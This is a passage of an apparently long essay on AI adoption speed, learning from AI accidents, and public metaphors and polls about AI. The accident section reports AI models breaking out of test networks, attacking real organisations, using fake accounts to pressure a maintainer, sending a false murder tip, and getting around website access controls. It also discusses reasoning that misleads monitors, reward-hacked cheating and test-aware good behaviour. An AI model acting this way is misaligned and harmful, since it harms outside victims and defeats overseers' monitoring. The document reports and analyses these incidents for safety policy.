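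These cases show that individuals can bypass a slow institution. They show less about whether institutions reorganise, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still sees the same patients in the same hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of this use in their early stage of adoption. But this use weakens their argument that caution keeps AI out of high-stakes work, because nobody had to approve it.

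The AI Futures Project cares most about adoption in AI companies, government and the armed forces. AI companies have skilled staff, little regulation and strong reasons to use their newest models immediately. In 2025, the group expected AI to be improving itself within two to ten years, with each generation of models speeding up research on the next. Those systems could then help retrofit factories and persuade officials to cut red tape. On this view, slow adoption by ordinary businesses before then matters little.

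Narayanan and Kapoor responded to this argument in their original paper. They expected AI's role in AI development to grow gradually, without a single moment at which self-improvement begins, because developers already rely heavily on AI. They also argued that many more papers would not necessarily mean faster progress, and that the obstacles outside the laboratory would remain. The AI Futures Project agrees that the change will be continuous but denies that it will be slow, comparing it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

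The disagreement is about which delays more intelligence could shorten. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars, which took over two decades. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so progress was slow because the cars learned inefficiently from data, and AI could improve at that. This is a good answer about learning to drive, but showing that a car is safe takes longer. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every death on the road, so a company needs an enormous number of miles to show that its cars kill fewer people, however quickly they learned. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years also takes five years. AI research has fewer delays like these, because a researcher can often test an idea on a computer within days.

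As with code and releases, the steps that people must do limit the speed of AI research, and the limit disappears only when AI can do nearly all the steps. Tests in autumn 2026 suggest that it can't yet. Stewart reports that Epoch AI built a benchmark to find out whether the best models can automate AI research, and gives the short answer as "not yet". In November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the organisation tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. The rejected papers in Kapoor and colleagues' first tests also suggest that AI can't yet do nearly all the steps of research.

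These results favour Narayanan and Kapoor so far, but they don't refute a forecast that covers 2027 to 2035. The supply of AI labour is also growing fast. Jason Li of Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once on the leading models. Working without breaks, these agents would supply as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. Nobody knows whether businesses will find work for that many agents, and reviewers already struggle with the code that agents write.

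### Measurements that would favour each side

Both sides expect OpenAI's count of weekly users to rise, so the next figure won't help decide between the two views. Frequency of use is a little more informative. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) began a monthly series in October 2026 that will ask American adults the same core questions each time. The wording differs from that of the earlier polls, so the new results can't simply be treated as a continuation of the doubling between March and August.

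Results from software teams would be more informative. If releases and actual use of the new software begin to catch up with coding activity, AI is speeding up the steps after coding too, as expected on the fast view. People are still the bottleneck if agents write ever more code while releases stay about 30 percent higher. It would be similarly useful to track the price of a finished task that a customer accepts, including the cost of checking it. If that price fell anywhere near 13-fold a year, Roodman and Bye's comparison with electricity would become much stronger evidence of economic change.

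For the whole economy, the executives' forecast can be tested in 2029. If their firms then report gains of about 1.4 percent, AI will look like an ordinary technology at an early stage. Gains of 10 percent would be very hard to reconcile with a process that takes decades. The Census Bureau's question about employment could show a change sooner, provided the Bureau keeps its wording. Willison found that an executive order renaming AI "super intelligence" has already affected the survey.

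The AI Futures Project's main prediction is that AI models will make AI research faster, and testing it requires evidence from inside the AI companies. A benchmark can show that models are able to do research without showing that they speed it up. Outsiders would struggle to detect a speedup because the companies are also buying much more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, so better models could come from more chips rather than automated research. Separating the two would require measuring how much progress a company makes with and without its AI agents, using the same chips and the same number of researchers. The companies could run that experiment and publish the results.

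## Can society learn from AI accidents as it learned from fires?

People have learned to control most dangerous technologies partly through accidents. This learning takes time, so the speed of AI progress matters for safety as well as for the economy. People who compare AI to electricity, whether they want light regulation or a safety code, assume that society can learn about AI in the same way. They assume that failures will come one at a time, that somebody will notice them, and that people can fix the cause before something much worse happens.

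### Why people could learn from fires

When bad wiring set fire to a New England mill in the 1880s, the damage usually stopped at that mill or close to it. Nobody could overlook the fire, and the owner had to report it to collect the insurance. An inspector could examine the burnt wires, find the fault and look for it elsewhere. One group of insurers could learn what makes wiring dangerous from electrical fires at 23 of the mills it covered, in time to apply the lessons to buildings that had not yet been wired.

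Fires also don't adapt to the methods used to fight them. Sprinklers that could put out burning cotton in 1890 can still do it today, so good safety rules kept working and engineers could add to them. Arson is the exception, because an arsonist can turn off the sprinklers before starting the fire.

People often learned slowly from accidents. Congress took from 1838 to 1871 to get steamboat inspection right. The country could survive that delay because each boiler explosion killed only people on or near one boat.

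### Bostrom's argument against trial and error

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that society can't learn to handle existential risks this way. He sorts dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. Victims can recover from an "endurable" disaster, while a "terminal" one kills them or permanently ruins their prospects. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Car crashes, epidemics and the Chernobyl accident were all endurable for humanity as a whole, and such disasters have happened often enough for people to develop habits and institutions that deal with them. But with an existential disaster, he writes, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." People would have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it.

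One of Bostrom's examples is the first atomic bomb test. Some people at the time were concerned that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists had to rely on calculation because even a first trial could have caused the disaster. Such a fire turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as a risk because people can act only on what they know at the time.

He is right by definition about the final disaster, but people might learn from smaller failures before it. A critic writing for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, thinks a disaster that kills a large part of humanity is much more likely than one that kills everyone. The survivors could learn from such a disaster, but few people would accept learning that way.

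Narayanan and Kapoor have a better reply, since they expect a badly controlled AI system to fail at minor jobs first. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare their position to that of someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but not for electricity or computers. They expect that once the next stage of AI arrives, people will be better able to prepare for the one after it. This assumes AI won't advance so suddenly that it skips the stages in which people would have learned.

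A rough calculation shows why the number of warnings matters. Suppose each small failure gives people a 30 percent chance of finding and fixing the fault behind it. The fault would then go unfixed about 3 percent of the time if ten small failures came before a disaster, and 34 percent of the time if only three did. This assumes that each failure gives people an independent chance to find the fault. If they miss the first one for a reason that also hides the others, ten warnings may be little more useful than one.

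### The break-ins of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test, in the episode that ended in the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. On July 30, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to attack imaginary targets on a closed network. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the network connected to the internet.

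In August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported a similar failure. AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, the model sent malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. AISI (2026) found that this did no real-world harm but still called it serious.

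These are the small failures we would expect if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, though some did more damage than others. In an assessment published on September 9, Anthropic described how one Claude model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records when it attacked a real company with the same name as its imaginary target. Another Claude model published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. The victims could recover from all of this.

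The harm stayed small partly because of how the models behaved, not only because people contained it. Anthropic found that the models kept to their assigned exercise, did not work together and did not hide what they had done. One stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real. But when Anthropic reran that test from earlier points, the model usually carried on, so it may have stopped by luck.

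### Months without an alarm

A mill owner learned of a fire the same day, but AI companies took months to find many of these failures.

| What happened | When (2026) | Found or made public |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January | Found in August |
| An OpenAI model spent someone else's cryptocurrency | June 26 | Found in September |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip about a murder | July 18 | Public in October |
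| An OpenAI grading model tried to file false reports on a test | October 6 | Public by October 16 |

Anthropic's first search missed the January break-in. Staff found it while collecting records for METR, which was going to investigate the other cases. By then two later models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, had also attacked real systems. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

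OpenAI had the same trouble. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports 19 cases on the company's disclosure page, most of them from May or June. OpenAI marked two of the four newest as critical. In one of the critical cases, a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the false murder tip came from a model that Anthropic had set to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Philadelphia police complained that for months nobody told them the tip was false (Landymore, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, 2026). The delay was itself a problem, because investigators can't discount a lead they don't know is false.

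The October case became public within ten days, but that may not be a sign of progress. A list made in mid-October can include an October failure only if somebody found it quickly. Any failures from that month that take until spring to discover will later raise the average delay.

### What the companies changed

The companies responded faster than Congress did to exploding boilers. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the tests had relied largely on one layer of protection, the setup of the test network. It paused its cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, then added stronger isolation and a monitor that can stop a model mid-action. It also asked outside testers to adopt similar practices. OpenAI cut its models off from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring. AISI paused its riskiest tests in August. Its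 *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by the start of October AISI had made the three changes it had promised and was resuming most of its work.

The companies also learned from each other. Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's disclosure, and it urged other laboratories to do the same. It later used details OpenAI had published to simulate the Hugging Face attack and test its own models in the simulations. In September, OpenAI began publishing cases under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new process for reporting safety problems inside the company.

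Some of the repairs were too narrow at first. Anthropic's August rules removed internet access from cybersecurity tests by default. On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude submitting forms and getting around restrictions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. It only then cut live web access for its internal tests generally, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Anthropic had reassigned about 150 product engineers to a security drive that spring but had overlooked the tests.

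Few of these changes are binding. Anthropic and OpenAI chose most of them, and either company could drop them if they became too expensive. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the October disclosures prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems. The directive puts pressure on companies, but inspectors and insurers enforced the wiring rules.

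### A failure that can adapt

Fire investigators can mostly trust physical evidence such as burnt wires, but investigators of AI failures often have to work from the model's own written reasoning, which may be wrong or misleading. In July Anthropic described its cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that everything around them was simulated. Six weeks later it withdrew that explanation and found no single root cause. It now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote.

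This also makes monitoring harder. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the monitor accepted the claim that nothing was real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked in simulations even when it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

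Training can also make an unnoticed failure more likely to happen again. Companies train models partly by having an automatic grader score their work and reinforcing whatever scores well. Yoshua Bengio thinks OpenAI's graders probably rewarded successful cheating before the Hugging Face attack, so that "such cheats become more likely next time." Anthropic tested a similar idea by training a model on 80 sets of tasks that it knew allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's released models misbehaved less. This experiment is close to what Merrill's laboratory did with switches. It is good evidence that cheating in training can contribute to such attacks, but it doesn't show that it caused the real break-ins.

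Later models give mixed evidence that the repairs worked. In Anthropic's simulation of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether the newer models behave better because of improved training or because they can tell they are being tested. If they behave better because they can tell, the companies would have taught them to pass tests, and the real improvement may be smaller than it looks.

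AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's next flagship model made unauthorised attacks more often than its predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. This shows that a newer model can be worse even after a well-publicised accident. It doesn't prove that OpenAI learned nothing, because AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, and OpenAI may have done much of the training before July.

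### What would make AI accidents useful

People can't learn from accidents they never hear about, and a company that searches hard for its failures currently looks worse than one that doesn't. Anthropic found its fourth break-in only because it kept looking. A law could remove the disadvantage of searching by requiring every developer of advanced models to search its records and report any failures by a fixed deadline, including those that did no harm. Developers should tell the people affected first. Competitors need enough detail to check for the same fault, but too much detail about an attack could help criminals repeat it.

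Outsiders also need to investigate. Anthropic's agreement with METR is generous, since it covers records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. But it lasts eight weeks unless both sides extend it, and it exists because Anthropic wanted it, whereas the steamboat service of 1871 did not need a shipowner's invitation. Investigators would also need to be able to rerun the AI model with the evidence changed, because the model's own explanation of what it did is unreliable.

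Reports and investigations will help only if AI capabilities grow slowly enough for people to use the results. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January failure, and AISI needed nearly two more to change its tests after August. At that pace, a fault could last nine months, long enough for a company to build several stronger models. In spring 2026 Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them, and when it stopped to review them, it flagged more than 10 percent. Testers are also struggling to keep up. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra models beat AISI's most difficult hacking test to date in its first round.

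Anthropic has said it wants a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to pace development. The proposal could also protect the lead of a company already ahead, but a company that slows down alone bears the burden of safety that benefits everyone. Bostrom made the same point in 2002 when he called reductions in existential risk a global public good, which markets tend to undersupply.

Even good reporting, independent investigators and slower progress would not help with a fault that stays hidden until a model is powerful enough to do irreversible harm. To guard against such a fault, somebody has to demand evidence of safety before any accident happens, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide.

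## Which comparisons the public and lawmakers use

Lawmakers need political support to require evidence of safety before any accident has happened, and people on both sides of the debate use historical comparisons to win support. But few Americans seem to think of electricity or the atom bomb when researchers ask them to describe AI in their own words. They mostly mention tools, brains, robots and search engines. Comparisons with older technologies are more common in politicians' speeches and in polls, where the pollster supplies them.

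### Metaphors in people's own words

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked nearly 13,000 Americans to complete a sentence beginning "AI is like" and to give a reason. They recruited about 1,000 people a month between May 2023 and August 2024, with a few months missing, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They threw out answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's and kept about 11,800. Software grouped answers with similar meanings, and the researchers then merged the groups by hand into 20.

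People most often compared AI to a tool such as a calculator or a hammer (10 percent), a brain (10 percent) or a search engine (9 percent), followed by an assistant and a robot (8 percent each). About a quarter of the answers likened AI to a brain, an assistant, a child or a teacher. Fifty-seven people, or 0.5 percent, called it a thief, usually because they thought it stole jobs or other people's work.

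Cheng and colleagues have no separate category for historical technologies. The nearest is "future shaper", with 5 percent of the answers. One person in this group called AI "the new light bulb", and others mentioned the industrial revolution, the internet and smartphones. The group also includes a "tech fad" and a runaway train, so fewer than 5 percent of all participants gave a historical comparison, unless the software put many of them in other groups. It put at least one such person, who ranked AI just behind nuclear proliferation as a threat to human existence, in the group that compared AI to a god.

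Even the participants who compared AI to older technologies often meant the comparison as a warning. One imagined giving a caveman a device that made fire and wheels, so that he never learned to make them himself. This participant expected AI to make people lazier and worried that they would stop learning to do things for themselves, whereas Pichai used fire to show that people can master a dangerous invention.

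The wording of the question probably explains part of the result. The researchers asked for the best metaphor for "how AI works", and electricity is a poor answer. People who compare AI to electricity or the bomb are usually talking about what it will do to society. A question about AI's effects might have produced many more comparisons to electricity, and more to the bomb.

The share of humanlike metaphors for AI rose by 34 percent over the period. To measure this, the researchers had a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it". "He is a teacher" is a likelier sentence than "It is a teacher", so comparing AI to a teacher counts as humanlike. Comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while comparisons to computers and search engines became less common. "Future shaper" showed no clear trend. The metaphors also became 41 percent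 warmer, based on how close their meaning was to words that earlier research had linked to warmth, and 8 percent less competent. Those two scores run from −1 to 1, so a large percentage change may be a small change in the score.

The metaphors people chose for AI were weakly related to how much they trusted it. Age, gender, race, the date and how often people used AI together explained 12 percent of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors explained another 3 percent, and adding the scores for warmth, competence and human likeness explained another 6. People who called AI a thief trusted it much less than others and were less willing to use it, while those who called it a brain or a god trusted it more and were more willing to use it. "Future shaper" had no clear link to either trust or willingness, perhaps because it mixes hopeful answers with fearful ones. These results don't show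 that metaphors change people's views, since people who already distrust AI may be more likely to call it a thief.

Cheng and colleagues' sample seems too young to be nationally representative, although they describe it that way. The average participant was under 38, and in the first month only 2.7 percent were 65 or older, compared with more than a fifth of American adults. Older people might well have thought of older technologies more often.

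### Progress and Pandora's box

An earlier survey asked a more open question and got more answers about AI's effects. In March 2020, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked 1,936 American adults for "the first thing that comes to mind" when they thought about AI (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). Almost half made a general comment about science or technology, most often about robots. Another 11 percent mentioned science fiction, such as the *Terminator* films.

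The researchers also looked for two ideas common in news about new inventions. "Social progress" is the idea that a technology is a way to solve problems and improve life, and "Pandora's box" is the idea that it will get out of control. They found the first in 9 percent of the answers and the second in 13 percent. The researchers supplied these labels, while the respondents wrote things like "helpful" or "scary". Fifty-six respondents, about 3 percent of the whole sample, said AI would take over or end the world.

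News stories from the same year leaned the other way, with social progress appearing in 55 percent and Pandora's box in 33 percent. So the public did not just repeat the press, though people who followed technology news were more likely to express both ideas. Respondents who mentioned progress supported AI about 0.4 points more than others did on a scale from 0 to 4, and those who mentioned Pandora's box supported it about 0.3 points less. The gaps remained after Brewer and colleagues accounted for education, party and other differences. Mentioning science fiction made no clear difference, which is a little surprising given how often people blame *The Terminator* for fears of AI.

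Many people see both promise and danger in AI. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults, in which 65.9 percent expected the use of AI in science and technology to let humanity "push beyond its current limits" and 59.4 percent expected it to cross boundaries that people should never cross. Because those figures total 125 percent, at least a quarter of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. Comparing AI to electricity and comparing it to the bomb may therefore each match something the same listener already partly believes.

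### Polls that supply the comparison

In a poll that ran from June 2 to 15, 2025 (Newsmax, *Gallup Poll*, 2025), Gallup came close to asking directly whether people accept the reassuring comparison. Respondents chose between two descriptions of AI, and each got 49 percent. Gallup's *AI* gives the first as "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements", which people will learn to use to improve their lives and society, and the second as "very different" from earlier advances and a danger to people and society.

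Responses split evenly, but each option combines two claims. No option fits someone who thinks AI is unlike anything before it and will do enormous good, or someone who thinks it is one more harmful product, like leaded petrol. Narayanan and Kapoor would also have trouble choosing, because they call AI a normal technology but don't assume that people will learn to use it well without better institutions.

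Gallup also asked how AI's effect on society would compare with that of particular inventions. Majorities expected AI to have more impact than robotics (66 percent), the smartphone (59 percent), the computer (57 percent), the internet (56 percent) and the telephone (52 percent). These answers measure the expected size of the effect, not whether people think it will be good. The list did not include electricity or nuclear weapons.

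In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a Washington think tank, asked 2,301 American adults to rank AI's importance against past innovations. The typical respondent put AI about level with the smartphone, while a sizeable group compared it to electricity or the steam engine and others to the digital camera, according to AIgazine, a news site about AI. An executive who tells Americans that AI is the new electricity is therefore probably claiming more than most of them believe.

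When the question is whether a technology has been good for society, the public puts AI in worse company. A YouGov survey from February and March 2026 found these shares of Americans saying that each had had a positive effect:

| Technology | Positive effect on society |
|---|---|
| Computers | 77% |
| The internet | 65% |
| Smartphones | 61% |
| Television | 56% |
| AI | 29% |
| Social media | 26% |

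More people thought AI's effect had been negative (43 percent) than positive. YouGov didn't ask anyone to compare the technologies directly, but the ratings suggest that the public sees AI as more like social media than like the computer or the internet.

In Gallup's poll, 71 percent of those who used generative AI every day chose the first, more reassuring description, compared with 35 percent of those who never used it. Gallup suggested that acceptance may follow as use expands, but the gap could also arise because people who fear AI avoid it. A single poll can't separate the two explanations. Researchers would need to interview the same people repeatedly, before and after they start using AI.

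### The printing press or the atom bomb

On May 16, 2023, a US Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University. Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked whether AI would be like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power widely and led to "greater liberty", or "more like the atom bomb", whose consequences "continue to haunt us to this day" (official transcript, Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024).

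Hawley asked this in an opening statement and did not put it to the witnesses one by one. He said nobody in the room knew the answer, because "the answer has not yet been written", and that it was partly up to Congress and the American people to write it. He treated the resemblance as depending on policy, whereas most speakers in this debate say which older technology AI resembles and then derive a policy from it.

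He also left out the religious wars and witch trials that followed the printing press. His contrast was partly about who would hold power, since he wanted AI to work for the liberty of the American people, "not for the power of the few." The press and the bomb do differ greatly in who holds the power they create. The contrast is less helpful as a guide to danger, because it omits technologies that spread power widely and are also very destructive. Cheap, capable AI that anyone can download might be such a technology.

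Altman chose the more hopeful comparison, telling the senators, "We think it can be a printing press moment," and adding that people would have to work together to make it one. But he also suggested licensing and testing requirements for the most capable models, which is closer to how governments treat nuclear material than to how they now treat books. Later in the hearing, Senator Richard Durbin objected that government was involved in nuclear research from the first day, while AI has no obvious boundary. Altman responded by citing the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for global rules. He said the supply of advanced chips was limited and that American power over the companies involved gave the United States a way to set standards. Much of the later argument over nonproliferation was about the same question. Kapoor and Narayanan, for example, doubt that restricting chips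 can limit the spread of AI the way restricting uranium limits the spread of nuclear weapons.

Montgomery called AI "just a tool" rather than comparing it to the press or the bomb. She argued, as people who describe it that way usually do, that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI and not the technology itself. Marcus compared current AI systems to "bulls in a china shop". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, thought some people might prefer to speak of a bomb in a china shop. Marcus wanted a new cabinet-level agency and perhaps an international AI safety body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

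Gizmodo's *Sen. Josh Hawley Says AI Could Be the Next Printing Press* reports that Senator Lindsey Graham also used the atom bomb comparison, although all three witnesses played down the most cataclysmic scenarios. Altman's testimony fits that description. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that he might have meant the threat to jobs. Altman responded by talking about jobs. When Marcus pointed out that Altman had never told the senators his worst fear, Altman said only that the technology could cause significant harm and "can go quite wrong". Two weeks later he signed the statement that listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

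Speakers at the hearing turned most readily to social media as a precedent. Blumenthal said Congress had "failed to meet the moment" on it, and Marcus said the country had acted too slowly. Durbin regretted Section 230, a 1996 provision that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. When he said he was unhappy with the results, Altman replied, "Me, either." The comparison didn't require anyone to imagine a catastrophe, and it gave both parties a reason to act early. It also matches the YouGov ratings, though those came almost three years later.

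In September 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal proposed that an independent body should license the developers of advanced models. Congress did not pass the plan.

### From licensing to electricity

Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, for a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, describes him and executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave urging lawmakers to take a hands-off approach. In 2023 Durbin had marvelled that companies were coming to Congress to "plead with us to regulate them." The new hearing's title presented AI as a race with other countries, which makes licensing look like a delay. But that July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a provision the industry wanted, which was meant to discourage states from regulating AI for ten years.

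By 2026 Altman was using a nuclear comparison at one summit and an electricity comparison at another. The G20 ministers who heard the electricity comparison then endorsed innovation, but their American hosts had already wanted that, so the speech may have made no difference.

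## Experiments on hopeful and frightening descriptions of AI

Researchers can measure how descriptions of AI affect opinion by giving randomly chosen people different descriptions and comparing their opinions afterwards. They can't test Altman's speech this way, because they can't repeat the G20 meeting without it. The most useful experiment would tell some people that AI is like electricity, fire, the printing press or Y2K, and others that it is like nuclear weapons or a pandemic. No one seems to have published such an experiment. Researchers have tested hopeful and frightening descriptions more generally, and campaigners have tested which warnings persuade people. A few of the texts they tested mention electricity or the atomic bomb in passing.

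### One sentence about progress or danger

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment within the March 2020 survey in which Brewer and colleagues asked 1,936 Americans for their first thoughts about AI. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group also read that some people say AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. A second group read instead that some people say AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity." A third group read both statements, and a fourth read only the definition. Everyone then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. Their answers gave each person a score from 0 (strongly against AI) to 4 (strongly for it).

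| Sentence | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Hopeful | 2.59 |
| Both | 2.55 |
| Neither | 2.50 |
| Frightening | 2.41 |

Only the difference between the hopeful and frightening groups was statistically significant, and it was small. If you picked one person at random from each of those two groups, the one who had read the hopeful sentence would be more supportive about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the sentences had no effect.

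A later paper restates the results as 59 percent support after the hopeful sentence, 55 percent after the frightening one and 58 percent after neither. Those percentages do not appear in the original article. They suggest that only the frightening sentence had an effect, but in the averages both sentences moved opinion by 0.09 points, in opposite directions.

Bingaman and colleagues also showed some participants pictures of Siri and Alexa, of friendly household robots, or of the murderous machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. The pictures had no clear effect by themselves, but they affected support when combined with the sentences. Average support was 2.70 among people who saw Siri and Alexa with the hopeful sentence, and 2.22 among those who saw the film villains with the frightening one. A vivid comparison might similarly give people a picture to go with a general claim about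 progress or danger.

### Whole articles

A single sentence is a weak treatment, so a longer text is a useful comparison. In May 2024 a different team surveyed 3,165 Americans and had some of them read a mock news article of just over 400 words. In the hopeful version, AI would bring better diagnoses, safer streets and personal tutoring. The frightening version covered the same subjects but warned of serious errors, unfeeling robots, surveillance and students who never learn to write. A comparison group read only a definition of AI.

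The articles had larger effects than the sentences, and the risk article had a larger effect than the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale, the hopeful article raised people's expectations of AI's effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.40 points, while the risk article lowered them by 0.80. The hopeful article raised support for developing AI by 0.24, and the risk article lowered it by 0.67. The published text gives the same pair of numbers for a separate question, whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying mistake.

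The risk article raised support for federal regulation of AI by 0.21 points. It also made people more inclined to agree that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. The hopeful article had no clear effect on either opinion.

The researchers dropped people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the comparison group had no article and could not be screened this way. The groups may therefore have differed in patience as well as in what they read, which may have affected these numbers.

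Hopeful messages can reduce support for regulation. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages about AI's effect on the environment with 2,142 Americans. Positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. Support for regulation probably fell because the messages addressed a particular reason for having rules. People who decide that AI is good for the environment have one less reason to restrict it, whereas an article about personal tutoring doesn't address worries about surveillance. If this explanation is right, the electricity comparison would weaken support for safety rules among people who took it to mean that AI is safe, but not among those who took it to mean that AI is useful.

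### Texts that mention the bomb or electricity

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, came closest to testing a nuclear comparison. They were mainly testing whether describing AI in human terms, for example by saying that a model "thinks", changes readers' views of it. Among 718 readers, it barely did. To check that a single reading session could change views at all, they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risk. One excerpt included a warning that AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons."

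After reading this packet, the 97 readers who passed a comprehension test had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing than before. Hou and colleagues report the strength of the evidence as a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The answers on society were about 147,000 times as likely if opinions had shifted as if they had not. For safety testing, the factor was 37. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, a question much closer to the packet's subject.

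So people's views of AI can change within an hour. But the nuclear comparison was a small part of the long, alarming articles, which might have had the same effect without it. Hou and colleagues also compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones. After reading three articles about disaster, people may have guessed what the researchers expected and answered accordingly.

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a poll that showed American voters five statements by well-known people without naming the speakers. One was Marc Andreessen's claim that AI is "certainly on par with electricity and microchips" and may be the best thing civilisation has ever created. It had the weakest result of the five, with 32 percent agreeing and 31 percent disagreeing. A milder statement from Sam Altman, about faster scientific progress, got 38 percent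 agreement and 18 percent disagreement. Pope Leo XIV's call for builders of AI to cultivate moral discernment got 60 percent agreement.

Andreessen's statement also says that spreading AI is a moral obligation and that people should not fear it. A voter could accept the comparison with electricity and reject the rest, or the reverse, so the poll can't isolate support for the comparison. Toscano and Stone wrote for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against federal limits on state AI laws, though they tried to word their questions neutrally and some respondents complained of a bias towards AI. Even a question about the comparison alone would show only how many people like it. The pollsters would have needed a similar group that never saw the comparison to find out whether it changes anyone's mind.

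### Extinction ranked against jobs and children

Campaigners for AI safety have to choose which risks to warn people about. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and those about existential risk came last.

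This method only ranks messages against each other. People had to reject something in every set of four, so a message could finish last and still be persuasive. Everyone in the study saw messages, so we can't tell whether the warnings about extinction raised concern, lowered it or had no effect. In a separate experiment with 1,200 Americans, which did have a comparison group, messages about existential risk increased both the perceived danger and support for regulation. A fearful tone raised perceived danger most, while a hopeful tone, which made regulation seem more likely to work, raised support for regulation most. The hopeful messages suggested that people could deal with the danger, which is very different from telling them that AI is the new electricity.

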